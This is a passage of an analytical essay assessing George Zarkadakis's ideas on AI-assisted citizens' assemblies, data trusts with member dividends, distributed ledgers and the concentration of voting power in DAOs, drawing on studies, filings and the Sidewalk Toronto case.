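Organisers have also started to use AI in large international assemblies. The Democratic Odyssey selected people by lot from 44 countries to discuss how the EU should prepare for crises, and met in Athens, Florence and Vienna in 2024 and 2025, according to Participedia. The Berggruen Institute's *A Democratic Revival 2,345 Years in Waiting* describes how the assembly used AI to help translate and to combine participants' views. European Alternatives (2026) evaluated the pilot partly through the organisers' own reflections. Such reflections can help future organisers, but they cannot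 separate the effect of AI from that of everything else at the meetings.

AI may help most with translation, which was costly at Meeting of Minds, where the interpreters often fell behind. Voxiberate's 2022 plans do not include using AI for translation.

### Objections and replies

Voxiberate promised "unbiased facilitation" by removing the central human facilitator. But an algorithm that clusters comments also depends on choices about which comments count as similar and how many clusters to show, and language models can pick up biases from their training text. Supporters can reply that human facilitators are biased too, and that judges in the DeepMind experiment found the machine's statements fairer. Drawing on the experience of 2006, Goldschmidt and Renn recommended keeping a full record of what citizens said, asking speakers to summarise their own points and letting citizens take part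 in the writing. An assembly could apply the same safeguards to AI and reject any summary that its members did not recognise as reflecting what they had said.

Another concern is who controls the software. Zarkadakis criticises platforms for serving their owners, and a company that sells assemblies to governments would also have its own interests, such as keeping its customers happy. Voxiberate's answer was to record votes and deliberations where others could audit them. Such a record can show that nobody changed the votes, but not why the software grouped the comments as it did. Publishing the code and instructions would help, as would letting an independent body run the system. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue for public investment in AI that spreads power more widely and treats communities as more than end users.

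Zarkadakis's process may also push people towards agreement. His slides from September 2022 state that deliberation "must lead to consensus", and the Cardano request proposed using tokens to encourage it. Paying people to agree would make their agreement much less informative, because nobody could tell whether they had changed their minds. Some political disagreements are also real conflicts of interest that rewording cannot resolve. Tessler and colleagues reported that the most successful statements in their experiment included dissenting views, so AI does not have to hide disagreement. A simpler solution is to publish minority positions alongside the recommendations, much as Goldschmidt and Renn suggested for proposals that missed the two-thirds threshold.

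Chwalisz and colleagues worry more about how AI affects the citizens. They argue that assemblies train people in skills such as reasoning, listening and reaching a shared judgement, which weaken without practice. They distinguish AI that replaces these skills, such as a program that weighs competing arguments for citizens, from AI that can support them, such as a program that turns a dense briefing into a podcast. They report that some practitioners describe an AI summary handed back to a group as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own ideas. It is better if a facilitator checks the draft and the group then revises it.

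By this standard, Zarkadakis's learning module would support citizens' reasoning if it helped them find and understand evidence, but Chwalisz and colleagues would object if it decided on its own what each person needed to know. Their claim that decisions are better when citizens exercise these skills is still a hypothesis, as they acknowledge. Each assembly also trains very few people. If AI made assemblies cheap enough to hold thousands more, the public might gain more practice overall even if each participant gained a little less.

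None of this helps if governments ignore the recommendations. GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens* reports that member states' governments would not guarantee a proper follow-up to the citizens' panels of the Conference on the Future of Europe, an EU consultation held in 2021 and 2022. The European Commission claimed to have acted on the panels' recommendations, but proposed an agricultural reform that contradicted them. Cheaper assemblies could make the problem worse, since a government could hold more of them without intending to act on any.

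The most promising replies involve changes to institutions. In Missions Publiques' *Citizens assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope*, the political scientist Graham Smith points to the German-speaking region of Belgium, where a permanent citizens' council monitors what happens to each assembly's recommendations. By contrast, when French politicians debated a €9 tax on plane tickets, few people knew that the citizens' climate convention had proposed it. Software could help a council track hundreds of recommendations, but politicians would still have to give the council the right to demand an answer.

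## Data trusts, data cooperatives and distributed ledgers

Zarkadakis wants citizens to share in the money that companies make from their data. His fullest account of the plan outside the book is *How data trusts can democratize the AI economy and accelerate innovation* (2020), an article he wrote for the Atlantic Council a month after the book came out.

### From property rights to dividends

Put in order, the article's proposals form a chain:

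1. Legislators recognise property rights in data.
2. People pool their data in an independent trust, which makes sure they have consented and removes details that identify them. Its legal duty to put their interests first is called a fiduciary duty.
3. Members elect the trustees, audit their performance and vote on the trust's constitution and policies.
4. Companies and governments pay the trust for access.
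5. The trust pays its members a yearly dividend.

The trust is meant to solve what Zarkadakis calls the "privacy versus utility dilemma". Data is most useful when companies combine it, but they can rarely share personal data without breaking the law or spending heavily on compliance. He imagines a trust that gives healthcare companies secure access to patient records, genetic data and insurance data together.

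In an ordinary legal trust, trustees look after an asset on behalf of beneficiaries, as MIT Technology Review explains in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *How data trusts can protect privacy*. The beneficiaries can enforce the trustees' fiduciary duty even without a vote. A data cooperative, by contrast, belongs to the members whose data it pools, and they control it by voting. Zarkadakis combines the two in "data trust cooperatives", which trade unions, professional associations, mutual companies and cities could run. The trustees' duty would still protect members too busy to attend meetings. But it could conflict with the members' vote, for example if most members wanted the higher dividend from a deal that the trustees considered a threat to privacy.

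Zarkadakis favours mutual over individual ownership because data becomes valuable when it is combined with other data. Researchers can learn little about how well a drug works from one patient's record, but 100,000 records might show them which patients it helps. A lone seller would also have little bargaining power, since a company can easily do without one person's data.

Zarkadakis also had a professional interest in data trusts. His employer, Willis Towers Watson, piloted one in the insurance industry, and he argued for them in the *Harvard Business Review* in November 2020 (Zarkadakis, 2020). *Data sharing models in the insurance industry* (Holland, Zarkadakis et al., 2021) reports that the pilot gave companies an incentive to share data on a common problem, provided they had clear rules, technology that protected privacy and an agreement on how to divide the gains. One privacy technology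 was federated learning, which trains an AI model on each company's data without collecting the data in one place.

According to a case study by Digital Jersey, the data stayed with the companies that owned it, and Willis Towers Watson and its partners acted as stewards themselves. The pilot is some evidence that businesses will share data under these conditions, although it comes from a company with an interest in the result. Because the members were businesses, the pilot did not test whether citizens would elect good trustees or earn a worthwhile dividend.

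### Could the dividends fund a basic income?

Zarkadakis suggests that data trusts could help fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, without higher taxes or more borrowing. The payment would support people whose work and income suffer from automation. To show what data is worth, he cites American Airlines' loyalty programme, AAdvantage. The article values it at $18 billion to $30 billion, the range the airline's finance chief, Derek Kerr, gave at an investor conference, according to TravelMole's *American plans to use loyalty program as collateral for Fed loan*. Zarkadakis gave Cosmic Log a slightly higher range, up to $31.5 billion.

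American Airlines' *Form 8-K* (2021), a filing that includes a presentation to investors, counts more than 115 million accounts, but only 23 million members were active in 2019. Suppose the members owned the entire programme and received 5% of its value every year. Taking the lowest and highest of the valuations gives these amounts:

| | Shared among 115 million accounts | Shared among 23 million active members |
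|---|---|---|
| Value per member | $157–$274 | $783–$1,370 |
| Yearly dividend at 5% | $8–$14 | $39–$68 |

Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, proposed a basic income of $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year. The highest dividend in the table is about 0.6% of the annual amount, so a person would need shares in about 175 equally valuable programmes to match it. A higher rate of return would still leave the dividend far below Yang's figure. If the programme had paid out all of its $3.1 billion in net operating cash from 2019, each active member would have received about $137.

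The valuation is also for a business that sells miles, not for its data. Zarkadakis calls the programme "effectively a database", but by the airline's own accounting, all of the $5.9 billion it took in during 2019 came from selling miles. Banks that issue its credit cards and other partners outside the airline industry paid $3.9 billion of this, American and other airlines paid $1.5 billion, and members paid the rest. Citibank and Barclays buy miles to reward customers for using their cards, and the customers want the miles because they can exchange them for flights. Data about members helps the airline sell more, but a trust that had the database and could not provide flights would have much less to offer a bank.

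The programme is still a valuable business. American Airlines borrowed only $550 million of the federal loan backed by the programme, and repaid that amount in 2021 from a $10 billion financing also backed by the programme.

Zarkadakis can reply that he offered dividends as only part of the solution, and that people could belong to several trusts. Medical data might also be worth more than a record of someone's flights. But data dividends would also be unequal, which is another weakness in a basic income. American says 40% of AAdvantage's active members have household incomes above $100,000, based on information about roughly half of them. Advertisers and banks will often pay more to reach people with money to spend, so the largest dividends might go to those who need them least. A government could collect some of the money and share it with everyone, but that would be a tax, which Zarkadakis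 hoped to avoid.

### The Toronto example

Zarkadakis also argues that an independent data trust, run democratically by citizen representatives, might have saved a smart-city project on Toronto's waterfront. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a district with sensors and cameras in public places. In his account, the company tried to control both the collection and the processing of residents' data, failed to convince them of its good intentions and withdrew in May 2020. He suggests that with such a trust the project could have gone ahead and created 44,000 jobs. Dezeen's *Sidewalk Labs reveals masterplan for Sidewalk Toronto neighbourhood* gives the same estimate.

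Zarkadakis does not mention that Sidewalk Labs had itself proposed a data trust. In an October 2018 presentation, Sidewalk Labs (2018) promised to discuss the trust's charter and governance structure, and acknowledged public concern that making money from data was a key part of its business model. Its full plan, published the following June, proposed an independent Urban Data Trust in the chapter on data, *Digital Innovation*. Anyone who wanted to collect or use "urban data", including Sidewalk Labs, would have to go through a review overseen by the trust. The company defined urban data as information gathered in the city's physical environment, including streets, publicly accessible spaces and some private buildings. Metropolis (2019) reported that its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, said the government would approve the trust.

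Opposition continued despite the proposed trust. According to Government Technology, critics objected to the mass collection of data and the risk to privacy. In April 2019, six months after Sidewalk Labs first presented the idea of a trust, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued all three levels of government and demanded a "reset" of the project. That autumn the company dropped the Urban Data Trust and agreed that Waterfront Toronto, the public body in charge of the site, would lead on digital governance. When Sidewalk Labs withdrew, Doctoroff said the project had become too difficult to make viable because of economic uncertainty during the pandemic, including in Toronto's property market.

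The episode does not refute Zarkadakis, because residents might have had more confidence in a trust they elected than in one designed by the company that wanted to install the sensors. But either kind of trust can only decide how to handle data, so it would not satisfy people who oppose the sensors altogether, nor would it have solved the financial problem.

### Data trusts in law and practice

The European Commission and India's government both included data trusts in plans in 2020, the year the book was published. Canada's Bill C-11 proposed public data trusts that would let organisations reuse data for "socially beneficial purposes" after removing identifying details, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2021). The bill died when Parliament was dissolved for the 2021 election, and its successor died in January 2025.

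The European Union went further with its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. The act recognises data cooperatives and bars companies that act as data intermediaries from using the data for their own purposes. This resembles the neutrality that Zarkadakis wants, but the act does not make personal data the citizen's property. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making registration voluntary for intermediaries.

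Progress in practice has been modest. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019) described a proposal for data trusts by the Canadian company Element AI as "only conceptual at this time". Some cooperatives are already operating. MIDATA, a Swiss health-data cooperative founded in 2015, lets its members decide which research projects may use their records, but it does not pay them. It shows that people can govern data together without a dividend, which supports Zarkadakis's political aims more than his economic ones.

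### Objections to owning data

One objection to property rights in data is that a trust does not need them. The Open Data Institute's *Data trusts in 2020* describes work on trusts to which people would hand over their data or their rights over it. People in Europe, for example, already have legal rights to see, move and delete their data, and a trust that exercised these rights for a million people would have considerable bargaining power. In an American law journal, Houser and Bagby (2023) explore how to build data trusts from bundles of contracts. Zarkadakis could answer that ownership gives people a stronger claim to the income, but a contract can also promise them a share.

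Ownership may also weaken privacy, because owners can sell their data. Someone short of money might permanently give up control of their medical records for a small payment. A trust could prevent this by renting out access for limited purposes and never selling the data. However, the trust would earn more by approving more uses, and members who depended on the dividend might not object. It would be safer to have one group of trustees approve uses and another negotiate prices.

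A third problem is that charging for data restricts its use, even though many people can use the same data at once without using it up, unlike land or fish. Zarkadakis wants trusts to narrow the gap between organisations rich and poor in data, but if trusts sold access to the highest bidder, Google could outbid a small company or a university. Lower prices for small buyers would widen access but reduce the dividends a trust could pay.

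### What a ledger would add

Zarkadakis wants data trusts and communities to use distributed ledgers to show where data came from, keep a record of votes that members can check, and divide ownership.

Zarkadakis told Cosmic Log that the software behind cryptocurrencies could guarantee the source and accuracy of data. A common method is to calculate a short code, or hash, from a file and store it on the ledger with the date and the supplier's digital signature. If anyone later alters the file, the code no longer matches. This method proves who supplied the file and whether it has changed since, but not whether the data was accurate to begin with. For example, a file of wrong readings from a faulty blood-pressure monitor would still match its code.

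Zarkadakis proposes digital tokens that represent shares in a data trust. Software could pay each holder a dividend automatically, and investors could trade the tokens on regulated exchanges. Trading would help a new trust raise money, but it would also let members sell their shares to people who had contributed no data. If the tokens also carried votes, a wealthy investor could buy control of the trust.

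Zarkadakis connects ledgers with Elinor Ostrom's research on commons such as fisheries and irrigation systems. In his 2022 slides, Zarkadakis lists rules for managing a commons based on her work. In paraphrase, a community should:

- set clear boundaries
- make its rules locally and let members take part
- hold people accountable once the rules are set
- deal with conflicts in graduated steps, cheaply and easily
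- work with neighbouring groups so that their rules fit together
- create further structures of governance as needed.

The slides do not explain how a ledger would carry out each rule, but it might help with some. A list of token holders sets the group's boundary, a recorded vote lets members make rules, and a public record of payments makes it easier to catch anyone who misuses the common fund. A program could impose graduated penalties, such as a warning for a first offence and a suspension for a second.

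Ledgers are less suited to settling disputes. If a hospital says it used patients' data for research and a member says it was for marketing, somebody has to investigate. Local rule-making also depends on people who know the resource and have to live with the rules, which is harder to achieve when anyone in the world can buy tokens.

### Why Zarkadakis called DAOs plutocracies

DAOs are the best available test of these ideas, because they already use tokens and recorded votes to manage common funds. In 2024 there were more than 13,000 of them, with $24.5 billion in their treasuries, according to *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (2024). Zarkadakis had identified their main weakness by 2022, when he titled a slide "DAOs are plutocracies", meaning that the rich rule them. He was selling Voxiberate's deliberation software as a remedy at the time, but independent research supports his claim.

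His slide cites *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022), a study of three DAOs: Compound, a lending service; Uniswap, an exchange; and ENS, a naming service. Each token counts as one vote, but only after its holder assigns it to a delegate, who can be the holder. On 1 March 2022, 8 delegates held a majority of the voting power in Compound, 11 in Uniswap and 18 in ENS. The average vote in Compound and Uniswap used fewer than 10% of all tokens, whereas shareholders of US companies vote about 70% of the time.

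The same study also contains evidence that this is not simply rule by the rich. Large delegates voted differently from small ones on only 6 of Compound's 84 proposals and on one of Uniswap's. In ENS, delegates who did not get most of their power from a single holder had about 60% of delegated votes, compared with less than 10% in Compound and Uniswap. Still, past agreement would not protect small holders when their interests differed from those of large ones.

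Later studies found similar concentration in larger samples. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, found that fewer than ten participants controlled a majority of the votes in 17 of 21 systems. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, reported that the top ten token holders had more than half the voting power in 39 of 48 DAOs with large treasuries.

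Pahari and colleagues also show how rules with sensible purposes can make the problem worse. Many DAOs require holders to register before voting, partly to prevent the organisation's own reserves from being used in votes, but on average only 21% of eligible tokens are registered. Some require voters to lock up their tokens for a period, which prevents an attacker from buying tokens, voting with them and selling them immediately. None of the DAOs with this rule had suffered such an attack. But many holders dislike being unable to sell, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary, which passes on most of the profits and keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the votes in Curve, a large exchange.

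The Curve example is especially worrying for Zarkadakis's plan because it shows people choosing income over a say in decisions. Members of a data trust might do the same if they could sell their votes or give them to whoever promised the largest dividend.

Delegation could help members who lack time to follow every decision, but they need to choose their delegates well. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) compared what people wrote in the forums of 14 DAOs with the record of their delegates, and found that delegates often did not share the priorities of the people they represented. Messias and Ide partly blame websites that rank delegates by voting power, which steers more votes to those at the top. Showing members which delegates share their views might help. Pahari and colleagues suggest letting holders split their votes among several delegates, and found less concentration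 in 0x Protocol, the one DAO in their study that allowed it.

Voxiberate added learning and discussion before a vote. This might produce better proposals and persuade more people to take part, and *Future of Algorithmic Organization* found that DAOs with wider participation had less concentrated power. But that is only a correlation, and discussion does not change how many votes each person has. If ten holders own most of the tokens, they can still reject whatever an assembly recommends.

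Giving each member one vote, as cooperatives usually do, would deal with the problem more directly. DAOs find this difficult because one person can open many anonymous accounts, and identity checks put people off. Goldfinch, a DAO that requires identity checks before voting, had only 0.43% of its tokens registered. A data trust would have an advantage here because it would normally need to know who its members are to get their consent and pay them. It could then give each member one vote that they could not sell. But a trust with a reliable list of members could also count their votes in an ordinary database and hire an outside auditor, so it might not need a blockchain.
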